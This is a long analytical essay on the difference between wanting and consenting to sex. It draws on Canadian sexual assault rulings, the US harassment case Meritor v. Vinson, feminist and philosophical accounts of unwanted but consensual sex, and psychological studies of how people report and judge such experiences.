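Justice Major himself relied on the same distinction when he discussed fear. Under the Code, consent has no effect if a person submits because of force, threats, fraud or the exercise of authority. In a case of fear, he wrote, the question is whether the complainant believed that she could only comply or be harmed, not whether she "would have preferred not to engage in the sexual activity". He then described a complainant who did not want the touching but decided to permit it because she was afraid. If consent were simply wanting, she would not have consented, and no one would need to ask whether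 fear had made her consent ineffective. The rule about fear is needed because people can agree, freely or not, to things they do not want.

### What later judges did with the word

The Court has never withdrawn the definition. In its later decisions, though, the judges have increasingly reasoned in terms of agreement.

In *R. v. J.A.* (2011), a woman had agreed to let her partner make her unconscious, and the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether she could also consent in advance to sexual acts he would perform while she was unconscious. The court held, six to three, that she could not. Chief Justice McLachlin wrote that consent to sexual activity requires a conscious mind throughout, partly so that people can always ask their partners to stop. The dissenters thought the woman had consented while awake. Xtra's *Supreme Court rules in advance-consent-to-sex case* quotes them as saying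 that nobody had suggested she revoked her consent before she came round, "or even in her own mind".

The majority's view is hard to reconcile with a definition of consent based on desire, because many desires last through sleep. Someone who has longed for years to see Venice still wants to see it while asleep. In that sense, an unconscious person may well still want what she wanted an hour ago, but she cannot give the "conscious agreement" that the majority required for every sexual act in the encounter.

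But *J.A.* does not fit neatly with the idea of consent as an exercise of authority either. People can usually exercise authority in advance, as patients do when they agree to surgery before the anaesthetic. In sexual cases the Court requires a person's consent to continue from moment to moment, which makes it more like an attitude than like signing a form. This requirement is justified as protection for a sleeping partner, who cannot object when the other person goes beyond what they agreed. Parliament later wrote it into the Code, which now provides that consent must be present when the activity takes place and that an unconscious person gives none. In a short 2022 ruling, the Court also rejected "broad advance consent" as a basis for acquitting two men.

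In *R. v. G.F.* (2021), ten years after *J.A.*, the Supreme Court of Canada restored two people's convictions in a case about whether the complainant had been too intoxicated to consent. Justice Karakatsanis wrote that consent requires a person to form "a conscious agreement in their own mind" (quoted on judges-juges.ca). To be capable of this, the person must understand the physical act, its sexual nature, who the partner is, and that they have the choice to refuse.

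The last item on her list, understanding that one may refuse, would be puzzling if consent were a kind of wanting. A person can want something without knowing that they may refuse it. A drunk guest who thinks the host has made dessert compulsory may still want dessert. But this understanding matters to agreeing, because agreeing means settling something that one could have settled differently.

In the Supreme Court of Canada case *R. v. Kirkpatrick* (2022), what the complainant wanted differed from what she had agreed to. She testified that she had gone to Ross Kirkpatrick's home because she "wanted to have sex", and that she had told him she would do so only with a condom. He wore one the first time but not the second, and she realised this only at the end. The trial judge dismissed the charge on the ground that she had consented to all the physical acts that took place.

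All nine Supreme Court judges agreed that there should be a new trial, but they divided five to four over why. Four thought that an earlier decision about sabotaged condoms, *R. v. Hutchinson* (2014), required the prosecution to prove fraud, which includes showing a significant risk of serious bodily harm. Justice Martin, for the majority, held that sex without a condom is a different physical act from sex with one. The complainant had made the condom a condition, so she had never agreed to what Kirkpatrick did. The prosecution did not need to show that he had deceived her or put her at risk.

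Justice Martin repeats the formula from *Ewanchuk*, that the absence of consent depends on whether complainants "wanted the touching to take place", but decides the case by comparing what happened with "what, if anything, was agreed to". The difference matters because someone who insists on a condom for safety may find sex without one more attractive, and her condition still binds her partner. Justice Martin also holds that a complainant's reasons for giving or withholding consent are irrelevant, which would make little sense if the court had to discover what the complainant desired.

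Provincial judges have done the same. In *R. v. Wesaquate* (2022), as quoted by judges-juges.ca, Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal summarised the law of consent in terms of voluntary and conscious agreement, without using the word "wanted". Canadian judges have quietly changed their wording.

English judges have been more explicit. According to LawTeacher's *R v Watson 2015*, a trial judge told a jury that consent could range from willing enthusiasm to reluctant acquiescence, and the Court of Appeal accepted this. But it objected when he contrasted free consent with giving in to a demand that the complainant felt unable to resist. The appeal judges held that a person may feel unable to resist and still be free to choose, in which case she has consented reluctantly. This clearly distinguishes not wanting from not agreeing, but it is uncomfortable because many people would say that someone who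 feels unable to resist a demand is not choosing freely. A court that separates the two attitudes must still decide when reluctance has become submission, which is hard.

### For and against the Court's wording

The word "wanted" was useful in 1999 because it let the Supreme Court make the complainant's own state of mind decisive. The trial judge had let her outward composure outweigh his own finding about what was in her mind. Under the Supreme Court's approach, no one could infer consent from her clothes, or from the fact that she lay still and did not fight. Her behaviour could still be evidence of whether she was telling the truth. But if the court believed her, her account settled whether she had consented, however strongly her conduct seemed to contradict it.

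Justice Major also did not have to choose between wanting and agreeing, since the complainant had done neither. He quoted the Code's phrase "voluntary agreement" one paragraph before his own definition and gave no sign that he saw a conflict. Perhaps by "wanted" he meant something like "was willing". The Supreme Court of Canada's official French summary slightly supports this reading, since it translates "wanted" as *voulait*, from a verb that can mean to will as well as to want. But it also describes the touching that the law forbids as *non souhaités*, "not wished for", so the French is inconclusive.

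A deeper defence appeals to the law's purpose. Justice L'Heureux-Dubé, who agreed with the result in *Ewanchuk*, had written in an earlier case that women have a right "to engage only in sexual activity that they wish to engage in". If the law aims to protect that right, it may seem natural to include the wish in the definition of consent.

The criticism is that the Court was right to look to the complainant's state of mind but wrong to define consent as wanting. Her state of mind includes her decisions as well as her desires, and a court can make it decisive without asking about desire. The wording in *G.F.*, "a conscious agreement in their own mind", concerns the complainant's state of mind just as much as the wording in *Ewanchuk* does, and it excludes inferences from dress and passivity equally well. So the advantages claimed for "wanted" come from asking about the complainant's own mind,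 and the Court could have had them without the word. Vandervort preferred "voluntary agreement" on the ground that the law should treat the complainant as a decision maker with control over her own sexuality. Asking what she wanted treats her more like someone reporting her inclinations.

Defining consent as wanting can also hurt the people the definition is supposed to protect, because it makes a woman's attraction to the accused evidence on the central issue rather than a distraction. The complainant in *Kirkpatrick* said in court that she had wanted to have sex, and a lawyer relying on the literal definition could have tried to use this against her. Under the Code's definition she can admit it safely, because the condition she set is what matters.

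One can respect the right to engage only in sex that one wishes for without including wishes in the definition of consent, because it is a right to refuse whatever one does not wish for. The tired wife had that right and chose not to use it. Convicting her husband, or even declaring that he had committed the act element of a crime but was not to blame, would take the decision away from her.

In 2026 Canadian lawyers argue mainly about fault, and much less about what "consent" means. Grant and Benedet (2026), in *Sexual Assault, Fault and the Charter*, contend that courts have all but nullified the part of the Code that denies a defence to an accused who did not take reasonable steps to find out whether the complainant was consenting. They urge the Supreme Court to treat this provision as a separate route to conviction, available whenever the accused fails to raise a reasonable doubt that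 he took such steps or that he was mistaken about communicated consent. They also criticise the 2025 Ontario trial ruling in the Hockey Canada case for assessing consent without carefully analysing power.

Grant and Benedet point out that a law based on agreement leaves something out, though they do not propose a return to "wanted". The claim that women have a right to grant men access to their bodies, they write, "says very little" about how social relations between the sexes shape that decision, or about women's pleasure or desire. A woman may repeatedly agree to sex she does not want, largely because of her position and without any threat. If her agreement is legally voluntary, Canadian sexual assault law does not cover her case. American workplace harassment law sometimes can, because its test is whether an advance was unwelcome.

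## Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson: voluntary but unwelcome

In 1974 Mechelle Vinson got a job as a trainee teller at a Washington bank branch managed by Sidney Taylor. She worked under him for four years and rose to assistant branch manager. Nobody disputed that she had earned her promotions. In 1978 the bank dismissed her for taking too much sick leave, and she sued Taylor and the bank for sexual harassment.

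### The ruling

Vinson testified that Taylor behaved like a father to her while she was on probation. Then he took her to dinner and suggested they go to a motel. She refused at first but eventually agreed because she was afraid of losing her job. She estimated that they had intercourse 40 or 50 times over the next several years. She also said he fondled her in front of colleagues and raped her by force on several occasions. Taylor denied all of it.

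The trial judge did not decide whether Vinson or Taylor was telling the truth. The judge found that if they had a sexual relationship, it was "a voluntary one" that had nothing to do with her job or promotions, and concluded that Taylor had not harassed her.

In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Vinson could pursue her claim. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by sex in the terms and conditions of work. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Court, held that a supervisor's sexual advances can amount to such discrimination even if they cost the employee no money, provided they are severe or pervasive enough to make her workplace abusive. He wrote that the question is whether she indicated by her conduct that the advances were "unwelcome", and that an employer cannot defend itself by showing that she took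 part voluntarily, in the sense that nobody forced her. The Court sent the case back for further proceedings without deciding whether Taylor, Vinson's supervisor, had made any advances.

Vinson's case is a poor example of valid consent to something unwelcome, because fear of losing a job may be enough duress to make consent invalid, and nobody consents to forcible rape. But under the ruling she did not have to show that her consent was invalid, and the ruling also covers clearer cases. Suppose a bookkeeper's employer asks her out. He has never threatened anyone and would not sack her for refusing. She agrees to dinner, and some weeks later to sleep with him, mainly because each refusal would make it more awkward to share a small office with him. She knows what she is agreeing to and could say no. Her consent is arguably valid, but she would have been happier if he had never asked.

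### Why agreement settles less at work

Refusing a supervisor is usually riskier than refusing anyone else. A woman whose neighbour makes a pass at her can turn him down and stop visiting him. Vinson would have been refusing Taylor, her supervisor, and the bank's grievance procedure apparently required her to complain to him first. Even a well-meaning boss cannot remove this risk by promising that nothing will happen, because the employee can test the promise only by refusing. She therefore has a reason to say yes that has nothing to do with whether she likes him.

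Consent also cannot cover the advance itself, because the supervisor has already made it by the time the employee agrees or refuses. The advance may be what changes her job. A teller who fends off her manager three times a week and never gives in has consented to nothing, but she still works under conditions that her male colleagues do not.

In *Rape Redefined*, MacKinnon (2016), a legal scholar who had worked on Vinson's brief to the Court, compares harassment with unequal pay. A woman may knowingly accept a lower wage than a male colleague, but her acceptance doesn't make their wages equal. MacKinnon admits that the comparison is imperfect, since a low wage is still some benefit, but it explains why agreement is no defence under Title VII. Vinson's consent, if valid, would defeat a complaint that Taylor had trespassed on her body. But Title VII concerns the terms on which women can hold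 a job, and those terms can be unfair even if one woman agrees to them.

MacKinnon points out that where criminal law defines rape as requiring a threat of bodily harm, sex that an employer obtains by threatening someone's job counts as consensual. She says this is a large part of why lawyers created the harassment claim. MacKinnon (2020), in *Equality*, describes harassment as imposing unwanted sexual attention on a person "who is not in a position to refuse it". This description fits Vinson's account well but fits the bookkeeper less well, because the bookkeeper can refuse, even though she would lose a lot by doing so.

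### Proving that an advance was unwelcome

Justice Rehnquist described the test in two ways. He first asked whether the employee *indicated by her conduct* that the advances were unwelcome, and a paragraph later whether she *found* them unwelcome. The first version is about what she expressed and the second about what she felt, much like the two meanings the Canadian court gave to "consent" in *Ewanchuk*. An employee who smiles at her manager's jokes because she is afraid of him might pass the second test and fail the first. Requiring some outward sign is fairer to a supervisor who could not otherwise know, but MacKinnon objects that courts often make the employee risk the consequences of objecting before she can sue.

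Whichever version a court uses, it must infer the complainant's attitude from evidence, and the justices disagreed with the appeals court about which evidence to allow. The trial judge had heard a good deal of testimony about Vinson's clothes and sexual fantasies. The appeals court thought such testimony "had no place in this litigation". Rehnquist replied that a complainant's sexually provocative speech or dress is "obviously relevant" to whether she found particular advances unwelcome. He left trial judges free to exclude such evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice outweighed its value.

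His view has some merit. If an employee had repeatedly invited her manager to a motel, a court could hardly decide whether she welcomed his advances without hearing about it. But clothes and fantasies are much weaker evidence than an invitation, because the court needs to know what she thought of one man's conduct. A woman's style of dress shows at most how she likes to look, and talking about her sexual fantasies does not show that she would welcome advances from her manager.

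Critics complain that the test makes the complainant's desires an issue in the case, which gives the other side a reason to investigate everything she has ever seemed to want. Defining consent as wanting carried the same danger in Canada. MacKinnon forcefully makes this complaint about consent in rape trials, but it applies at least as much to welcomeness, the standard she prefers.

MacKinnon answers that the problem rarely arises in practice. She finds that welcomeness is "almost never" an issue in reported harassment cases, and that some courts have firmly separated one relationship from another. In 1996, a federal appeals court held that an employee's private, consensual sexual activities do not waive her protection against unwelcome harassment. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, since reported cases leave out the women who settled or never sued because they dreaded the questions.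 MacKinnon acknowledges that nobody knows how often defence lawyers use the doctrine before trial to pry into a plaintiff's sex life.

Vinson tried to call other women from the bank to testify that Taylor had touched and fondled them too, but the trial judge did not let her present the full pattern as part of her main case. The Supreme Court mentioned this but did not rule on it. *Harassment Because of Sex* (Onwuachi-Willig, 2020) rewrites the Court's judgment for a collection of feminist versions of employment cases. It makes the exclusion of those witnesses one of the questions for decision, alongside the relevance of voluntariness and of the complainant's dress and speech. Testimony from Taylor's other subordinates would have been evidence of what he did, whereas testimony about Vinson's fantasies invited the court to speculate about what she might have liked.

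Onwuachi-Willig also differs from Rehnquist in asking whether a complainant's dress is relevant to whether *harassment occurred*, rather than to what the complainant *found unwelcome*. It is easy to answer yes to Rehnquist's question, because almost anything about a person may have some slight bearing on her tastes. It is much harder to explain how clothing could help show whether a manager followed his employee into the women's restroom, as Vinson also said Taylor did.

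The unwelcomeness requirement is still American law, although the agency that enforces Title VII against private employers has withdrawn its most recent explanation of how to apply it. In January 2026 that agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), voted two to one to withdraw its 2024 guidance on workplace harassment. The dispute was about gender identity. *EEOC Rescinds 2024 Harassment Guidance Addressing Gender Identity Under Title VII* (James, Param and Blakely, 2026) traces the vote to a presidential order of January 2025 and a Texas federal court's decision in May 2025 against parts of the guidance. In announcing the vote, the EEOC (2026) quoted its chair, Andrea Lucas, as saying that Supreme Court precedent on harassment remains "firmly in place"; that precedent includes *Meritor*.

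### Whether welcomeness should replace consent

If welcomeness is a better standard than consent at work, perhaps it is better everywhere. To judge this, it helps to separate three questions from Wertheimer's *Consent to Sexual Relations*: when sex is bad, when it is morally impermissible, and when it should be a crime. He borrows Judith Thomson's example of a boy who won't share his chocolates with his brother. The boy is greedy and callous, but he doesn't violate his brother's rights, because the chocolates are his. Breaking many ordinary promises does violate rights, but still should not be illegal. Wertheimer thinks that consent, properly qualified, determines whether sex is permissible, but he doesn't claim that it makes sex good.

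MacKinnon wants to remove consent from the definition of rape. The dictionaries she cites define consenting as yielding to, or acquiescing in, what someone else proposes. She takes this to mean that one person acts and the other lets him. She and Ichikawa both point out that people who were glad to have sex do not say they consented to it. She says that when anyone questions the consent standard, its defenders appeal to desire, as if consent and desire were the same. In her view, this is how consent got its good reputation, while courts apply the word to sex that nobody would call desired. In a 2008 case she cites, a drill sergeant had threatened to make a private's life hell and ordered her to have sex with him. A military appeals court reversed his rape convictions because the evidence did not show that she had refused consent.

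This is a powerful criticism of what courts have accepted as consent. But a defender of consent can agree with MacKinnon about the drill sergeant and say that the private's consent was invalid. Wertheimer asks whether a threat to fire someone is coercive, and under Canada's Criminal Code, submission obtained through the exercise of authority already doesn't count as consent. Stricter conditions for valid consent would deal with many of MacKinnon's examples without replacing consent as the standard.

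MacKinnon's deeper objection is that consent makes the case depend on what the woman was thinking when it should depend on what the man did. He could use exactly the same aggression on two occasions and be guilty only once. Replacing consent with welcomeness would not solve this problem, since a supervisor could invite two employees to the same dinner in the same words and harass only one of them. MacKinnon's proposal for rape law does better. She would redefine the crime by force and count inequality as a kind of force, and a court can find out who had power to dismiss whom without asking what either of them wanted.

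Welcoming something also does not amount to permitting it, because people are entitled to refuse what they would enjoy. So if welcomeness belongs in sexual ethics outside the workplace, it has to supplement consent.

### The harm in sex that people agree to

Robin West makes the best case for adding it. In a 2016 lecture that Melbourne Law School reported, she described how attention to consent can hide an injury. People rightly believe that sex without consent is criminal, but they then assume that sex with consent is unproblematic, and so risk "virtually defining the harms caused by consensual sex out of existence". For example, a woman might sleep with her boyfriend for years without wanting to and feel worse about herself each time. If she tries to explain this, her friends might ask whether he forced her and, when she says no, conclude that she wasn't harmed.

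West thinks the harm is political as well as emotional. A woman who repeatedly uses her body to meet a man's wishes may become alienated from her own wishes and come to feel less than his equal. MacKinnon quotes an earlier article in which West says a wife in an abusive marriage may in time want only to please her husband, because it is too dangerous to please herself. That article concerns rape within marriage, and not all unwanted sex does such damage. Some of the reasons for consenting that West lists in the lecture, such as stalling a threat of violence, also make it doubtful that the woman's consent is valid. West's claim is most distinctive, and least certain, for women who could refuse safely.

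In *Bad Sex and Consent*, Woodard calls consent a minimal standard, which in some cases merely removes one ground for complaint. She uses "Bad Sex" to mean sex that is consensual but still harms or wrongs someone, and she identifies three overlapping kinds.

In the first kind of case, a person agrees because of psychological pressure or because sex is the least bad option. The psychologist Nicola Gavey interviewed a woman called Lee, who sometimes had sex with a man after an hour of coaxing so that they could both go to sleep. In the second, the pressure comes from social expectations. Woodard imagines Jessica, who feels she owes Drew sex because he paid for dinner. In the third, which Woodard calls "epistemically unsafe", someone agrees, perhaps eagerly, while fearing that refusing would make no difference.

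In the third kind, the person may even want the sex. If her fear is correct, her partner has her permission but would have gone ahead without it, so he avoided violating her rights only by luck. In Lee's case, by contrast, the man sought her agreement and persisted until he had it. Woodard draws on the philosopher Ann Cahill, who argues that rape overrides or disregards a woman's sexual agency, while unjust sex of Lee's sort uses it for the other person's ends.

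Woodard writes mainly about harms because it is often unclear whether anyone is to blame. Drew is blameworthy if he knows that Jessica feels indebted and exploits it, but it is hard to fault him if he is innocently unaware of it, although she may be hurt just as much. Woodard thinks that if he is aware of the expectation, he probably ought to try to cancel it, for example by telling her that he expects nothing in return for dinner, though this may fail if she does not believe him.

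### Agreeing for someone else's sake

West concluded that sex is morally justified only if both partners desire it. This goes well beyond saying that unwanted sex can do harm, and it seems too strict. Suppose a man comes home from his father's funeral and would like to make love. His wife is tired and would not have thought of it herself. She says yes because she loves him and wants to comfort him, and afterwards she is glad she did. She did not want sex for its own sake, but it would be odd to call it unjustified.

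People often agree to things for others' sake, like the person in West's example who sees a film to please a partner or children. *The Ethics and Erotics of Permission*, Schaffner's (2024) review of the French philosopher Manon Garcia's book *The Joy of Consent*, lists concern for the other person among the reasons for agreeing to sex without desiring one's partner. Wertheimer asks, "with some trepidation", whether the partner with less desire in a long relationship might sometimes have a moral *reason* to agree. His trepidation is understandable, because a husband could easily mistake such a reason for something his wife owes him. But a reason to agree doesn't give the other person a right to sex, just as the boy's reason to share his chocolates doesn't give his brother a right to take one.

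West could reply that the wife did desire sex, as a way of comforting her husband. But then desire means wanting all things considered, and Lee wanted sex in that sense too, because she preferred it to another hour of coaxing. If West counts only wanting sex for its own sake, she condemns the wife's kindness, and if she counts wanting it all things considered, she has to count the sex as desired in the cases that worry her.

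Woodard instead tries to distinguish desiring sex as a kind of gift, which she allows is possible, from agreeing to it only to avoid something worse, such as exhaustion or the trouble of saying no. This distinction classifies Lee and the wife correctly, but it may not work in general. A woman who wants her husband to be comforted also wants to avoid leaving him miserable, and these are hardly two different motives.

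A better approach is to look at what would follow from a refusal and who would be responsible for it. If the wife had said she was too tired, her husband would have been a little sad and they would have gone to sleep. Lee had already lost an hour because the man would not accept her refusal. Vinson believed that she would lose her job if she refused. The other person's disappointment is an ordinary consequence of being free to say no, while pestering and threats are penalties that someone adds. This approach does not require measuring desire, and it explains why the bookkeeper's case is uncomfortable even though her employer means well. His position makes it hard for her to refuse, and although he did not choose that, he could have spared her by not asking.

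### Wrong although consented to and welcomed

One kind of case is difficult for both consent and welcomeness. Rees and Ichikawa describe a 20-year-old student who becomes infatuated with a married professor in his mid-forties. He notices and encourages it, mixing personal messages and innuendo into his comments on her work. He "accidentally" admits that he is attracted to her, and she kisses him. They have a secret affair for a couple of months. She feels no pressure and is thrilled by the whole thing.

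Rees and Ichikawa believe that the professor seriously wrongs her, but they reject the explanation many people would give, that she could not really consent given his power over her. Sex without consent is rape, they point out, yet people who want universities to ban such affairs do not usually call for professors to be prosecuted for sexual assault. This suggests that these people already accept, at some level, that the student consented.

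Saying that she did not consent may also hurt her. If she realizes years later that he mistreated her, and consent is the only standard anyone offers, she has to conclude either that he did not wrong her or that she was incapable at 20 of deciding whom to sleep with. Rees and Ichikawa call the second conclusion "agential demotion", which means treating someone as unable to consent when she is able. Accepting that conclusion may lead her to distrust her own judgement about much else. Rees and Ichikawa would rather let her say that she chose the affair freely and that he wronged her.

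The case counts against welcomeness as much as against consent, because she welcomed his advances and so would have no complaint under *Meritor*'s test. The case also doesn't fit Woodard's categories, since nobody pressed her, she was not making the best of a bad choice, and she never feared that he would ignore a refusal.

Rees and Ichikawa are more confident that there is a wrong than about what makes it one, and they suspect that there is no single explanation. But there is a plausible reply to someone who thinks that two adults who both want an affair, and both agree to it, can wrong only third parties, such as the professor's wife. Consent releases a person only from the duties it covers, and a teacher's duties to his students go beyond not touching them without their consent. For example, a teacher might let a pupil talk about football all year instead of doing mathematics, because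 they both prefer it. She agrees to this and enjoys every lesson, but he has still failed her, because he was supposed to educate her. The professor likewise used his comments on the student's work to court her. She gave him permission to kiss her back when she kissed him, but that did not release him from his duties as her teacher.

### What the law should punish

None of this implies that the state should prosecute people for unwelcome sex. Garcia warns against confusing right sex with good sex. The New Inquiry's *The Job of Consent* quotes her as saying that "we should aim to eliminate wrong sex" but that nobody can prevent bad sex entirely. The reviewer thinks Garcia falls into a similar confusion by equating moral sex with mutually desired sex, although people desire sex in different ways and for different reasons, including to distract themselves from grief. He describes meeting men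 through a dating app after each has said in detail what he likes. Despite these frank conversations, the sex is often awkward and a little disappointing, in ways that better consent would not fix.

Universities have sometimes tried to define consent to include everything that makes sex good. Schaffner quotes Georgia Southern University, which describes good consent as, among other things, "imaginative, enthusiastic, creative". This is harmless as advice to students, but as a rule for deciding whether one student has assaulted another, it would count a lack of imagination as misconduct. Woodard objects to stretching the category of rape in this way because she thinks it would make criminals of people whose conduct is not clearly criminal, and would misdescribe the experience of many of the people they hurt.

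Another reason for restraint, Wertheimer argues, is that a demanding standard can restrict the people it protects. A person's autonomy includes both being safe from sex she has not validly agreed to and being able to make sex permissible when she decides to have it. The law cannot maximize both. If only welcome sex were lawful, the wife whose husband came home from the funeral could not have had sex to comfort him without making him an offender, however clearly she said yes.

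The law can still act against people who obtain agreement unfairly or never check that they have it. Schaffner reports Garcia's interest in Sweden, which in 2018 created an offence of "negligent rape" for people who are grossly careless about whether a partner consents. The offence punishes a failure to respect the partner's decision, and courts can apply it without asking whether the partner desired the sex.

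Harassment law can use the more demanding standard because its reach is narrower. It covers advances that are severe or pervasive enough to change someone's working life, and a successful claim leads to damages or a court order, not to prison. Discouraging supervisors from propositioning their staff also does little harm, since a bank can operate without such advances, whereas a law that made married people afraid to ask each other for sex would do a great deal of harm. A university that forbids professors to sleep with their students can reason in the same way. Its rule restricts what professors may do with their position, and the university can adopt it without claiming that students are incapable of making up their own minds.

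## What studies find about agreeing to what one does not want

West said that most heterosexually active women have at some time consented to sex they did not want. Psychologists can check this claim by asking people, but deciding what to ask is harder. "Have you ever had unwanted sex?" sounds like a question about assault, yet the wife who comforted her husband after the funeral could truthfully answer yes, and a rape victim who had felt some desire for sex beforehand might answer no.

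### A two-week diary

O'Sullivan and Allgeier (1998), in *Feigning sexual desire*, asked 80 male and 80 female American college students in committed dating relationships to keep diaries of their sexual interactions for two weeks. The researchers studied occasions when a student showed willingness to do something sexual without feeling desire. In that time, 38% of the students consented to sexual activity they did not want.

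They did so most often to satisfy a partner's needs, to promote intimacy or to avoid tension in the relationship. Most reported the kind of good outcomes they had hoped for.

Although these students did not want sex for its own sake, many of them probably wanted it all things considered, because they preferred pleasing a partner to disappointing one. The diaries are therefore good evidence that people consent without desire, but weaker evidence that they consent to things they would on balance rather avoid. Such cases are most likely among students who agreed in order to avoid tension, which could mean anything from sparing a partner's feelings to placating someone with a temper.

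Diary entries are more trustworthy than memories from years ago because people have had little time to forget or reinterpret what happened. But two weeks is too short to detect the injury West describes, which builds up as a woman repeatedly sets her own wishes aside. Students in steady relationships may also differ from people who agree to unwanted sex with someone they have just met.

O'Sullivan and Allgeier also concluded that earlier estimates of how many people had experienced "unwanted" sex, meaning sex without consent, may have included sex that people had agreed to. Anyone who uses such an estimate to say how common sexual assault is needs to know how the researchers worded the question.

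### How common it is, and how people feel afterwards

For *Unwanted Consensual Sex Among College Students* (2025), Barnhart, Leahy and Wildey invited 6,500 randomly chosen undergraduates at one midwestern American university to take a survey. About a fifth responded, and the researchers analysed answers from 1,084 who had some sexual experience. Asked how often they consented to sex "even though they'd rather not have it", roughly half said never, 28% said rarely, 15% sometimes and 8% often. Women reported doing so slightly more often than men. Students less comfortable talking to partners about sex also reported it slightly more, though comfort accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

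Only half of these students said it had ever happened, which is odd given that 38% of the diarists did it within two weeks. But the diarists all had steady partners, and people may forget an evening when they were not in the mood. The wording of the questions also differed, with Barnhart and colleagues' question closer to wanting all things considered and the diary study's about desire. A student who feels no desire but is happy to please a partner might prefer to have sex, and so might not say she would "rather not".

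Surveys outside universities give much higher figures. In a Finnish study led by the psychologist Sabina Nickull, which Hedrih (2025) describes in *New psychology research explores the costs and benefits of consenting to unwanted sex*, 38% of 948 adults with partners said they had agreed more than a hundred times to sex they did not desire. Another 28% had done so a few dozen times and 31% a handful of times. The researchers invited 30,000 people chosen at random from the population registry, but only about 3% ended up in the analysis. People who remembered many such occasions may have been more inclined to take part.

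In *The Consequences of Sexual Compliance Scale (CSCS)*, the Finnish researchers Nickull, Lagerström and colleagues (2026) also used answers from 1,159 adults to develop a questionnaire with ten items about good consequences and ten about bad ones. People reported significantly more good consequences than bad. The researchers suggest that having sex without *initial* desire does not harm most people's well-being. "Initial" matters because desire sometimes arrives once people have started, in which case the sex is not unwanted throughout.

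These averages combine people whose experiences differed. According to Hedrih, people who had sex to feel closer to their partner, express love or enjoy themselves were the most likely to report good consequences. Bad consequences were most strongly associated with sexual distress and with having felt coerced by the partner in the past month. This fits the contrast between the wife who comforted her husband and Lee, whose partner would not accept a refusal.

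West could object that questionnaires are bad at detecting the harm she describes. If years of unwanted sex alienate a woman from her own wishes, she may report that she is content. That is possible, but a defender of West who dismisses every favourable report for this reason leaves no way to discover that a woman is unharmed. The Finnish results at least make it hard to believe that consenting without desire usually does serious damage.

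Researchers who want to separate this behaviour from coercion have to mention coercion in the question. *Actor Power and Perceived Partner Power Differentially Relate to Sexual Behavior* includes a measure of how often people have sex they do not desire without any pressure, threats or force from their partner. This is clearer than asking about unwanted sex, but it could still miss cases like Woodard's, in which a woman agrees because she fears that a refusal would make no difference. She might truthfully say that her partner never pressured her.

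### Wanting by degrees

Most of these surveys treat wanting as either present or absent. The psychologists Peterson and Muehlenhard (2007) thought this was too crude and developed a model in which wanting has several dimensions, each a matter of degree. A person can want or not want the sexual act, the consequences of having sex, and the consequences of not having it. A student might find the idea of sex with her boyfriend very attractive, be terrified of getting pregnant, and slightly dread his disappointment if she says no. Recording only that she wanted sex, or that she did not, would be misleading.

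They defined wanting as desiring something, feeling inclined towards it, or regarding it or aspects of it positively, and consenting as being willing or agreeing. They then asked college women to describe an experience of either rape or consensual intercourse, and collected 77 accounts of rape and 87 of consensual sex. The women in the rape group had communicated that they did not consent, or had been too intoxicated to consent.

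Artime and Peterson (2015), in *Feelings of Wantedness and Consent During Nonconsensual Sex*, report that half the women in the consensual group rated the sex as unwanted to some degree. In the rape group, 74 women rated how much they had wanted, beforehand, to have intercourse, on a scale from −3 ("strongly unwanted") to 3 ("strongly wanted"). Their answers covered the whole scale, and 19% of the women (about 14) reported some feelings of wanting sex.

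None of this made the rapes even partly consensual. The women had refused or were in no state to agree, and the men used force, threats or the women's intoxication to have sex with them. The women also did not want to be raped. They had felt some desire to have sex, but a person can have that desire without wanting to be raped, just as the guest in an earlier example could want a lift home without wanting the host to lock the car doors and drive off.

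Peterson and Muehlenhard also compared women who called what had happened to them rape with women whose experience met the definition but who did not use the word. The women who did not call it rape reported having wanted the intercourse more. Perhaps they reasoned that it could not have been rape because part of them had wanted sex. In that case, they mistakenly inferred from their own desire that they had given permission. Alternatively, a woman who has come to think of the event as a misunderstanding may remember more desire than she felt. The women were reporting from memory, so the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

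The women in the rape group also rated the statement "I felt that I consented or agreed to this experience" from 1, "not at all true", to 7, "very much true". Artime and Peterson report that 54% chose 1 and 46% chose a higher number. Even if consent is a mental state, a higher rating does not show that a woman partly consented. On Alexander's view, a person consents by waiving an objection, and feeling torn about whether to object is not waiving it. A woman too drunk to consent validly could also remember having felt willing. And "consented or agreed" is vague enough that a woman who stopped resisting because she was frightened might choose a 3.

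### When wanting and felt consent point in opposite directions

If wanting and consenting were the same attitude, people's ratings of the two should relate to other things in the same way. Artime and Peterson tested this with beliefs that often trouble people after a rape. They emailed the undergraduates at an American state university and analysed the answers of 189 women who had been raped at age 14 or later. Each woman rated how much she had wanted sex immediately beforehand and how far she felt she had consented. She also answered questions about whether she blamed her behaviour ("I should have fought harder") or her character ("I am passive"), and about how she saw herself and the world.

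The researchers expected women who reported more wanting or more felt consent to blame themselves more. This held only for felt consent, which was associated with more self-blame of both kinds and with more negative beliefs about oneself. Wanting was associated with *less* blame of one's character and with less negative beliefs about oneself and the world. The researchers also found a suppression effect, in which an association becomes clear only when the analysis holds a second, related factor constant, so a study that measured only one of the two attitudes could have missed part of the pattern.

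This is some of the best evidence that the distinction between wanting and consenting exists in people's minds as well as in philosophers' definitions. It does not show what causes what. Felt consent could result from self-blame, since a woman who blames herself may look back and decide that she must have agreed. The researchers also measured each attitude with a single question, and women who found the memory hardest to revisit may never have opened the email.

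### How observers judge

Jurors, friends and police officers also have to decide how much a person's desire matters when they judge a sexual encounter. In *Consent, wantedness, and pleasure*, Hills, Seib and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments on how British students make such judgments. They wrote 24 short stories in which "you" have sex with an acquaintance or partner. The sex was consensual or not, wanted or not, and pleasurable or not, with three stories for each combination. Participants rated how far each story described rape, from 1 for "not at all" to 8 for "definitely".

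The first 131 students rated the nonconsensual stories 5.03 on average and the consensual ones 2.22. Legally, only consent should have mattered, but the students also gave higher ratings to unwanted sex than to wanted sex (3.86 against 3.39), and to sex without pleasure than to sex with it (4.28 against 2.97). On a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, the effect was .79 for consent, .62 for pleasure and .27 for wanting. The average ratings from the 94 women in this group show how wanting and consent combined.

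| | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Consensual** | 2.10 | 2.75 |
| **Nonconsensual** | 4.62 | 5.02 |

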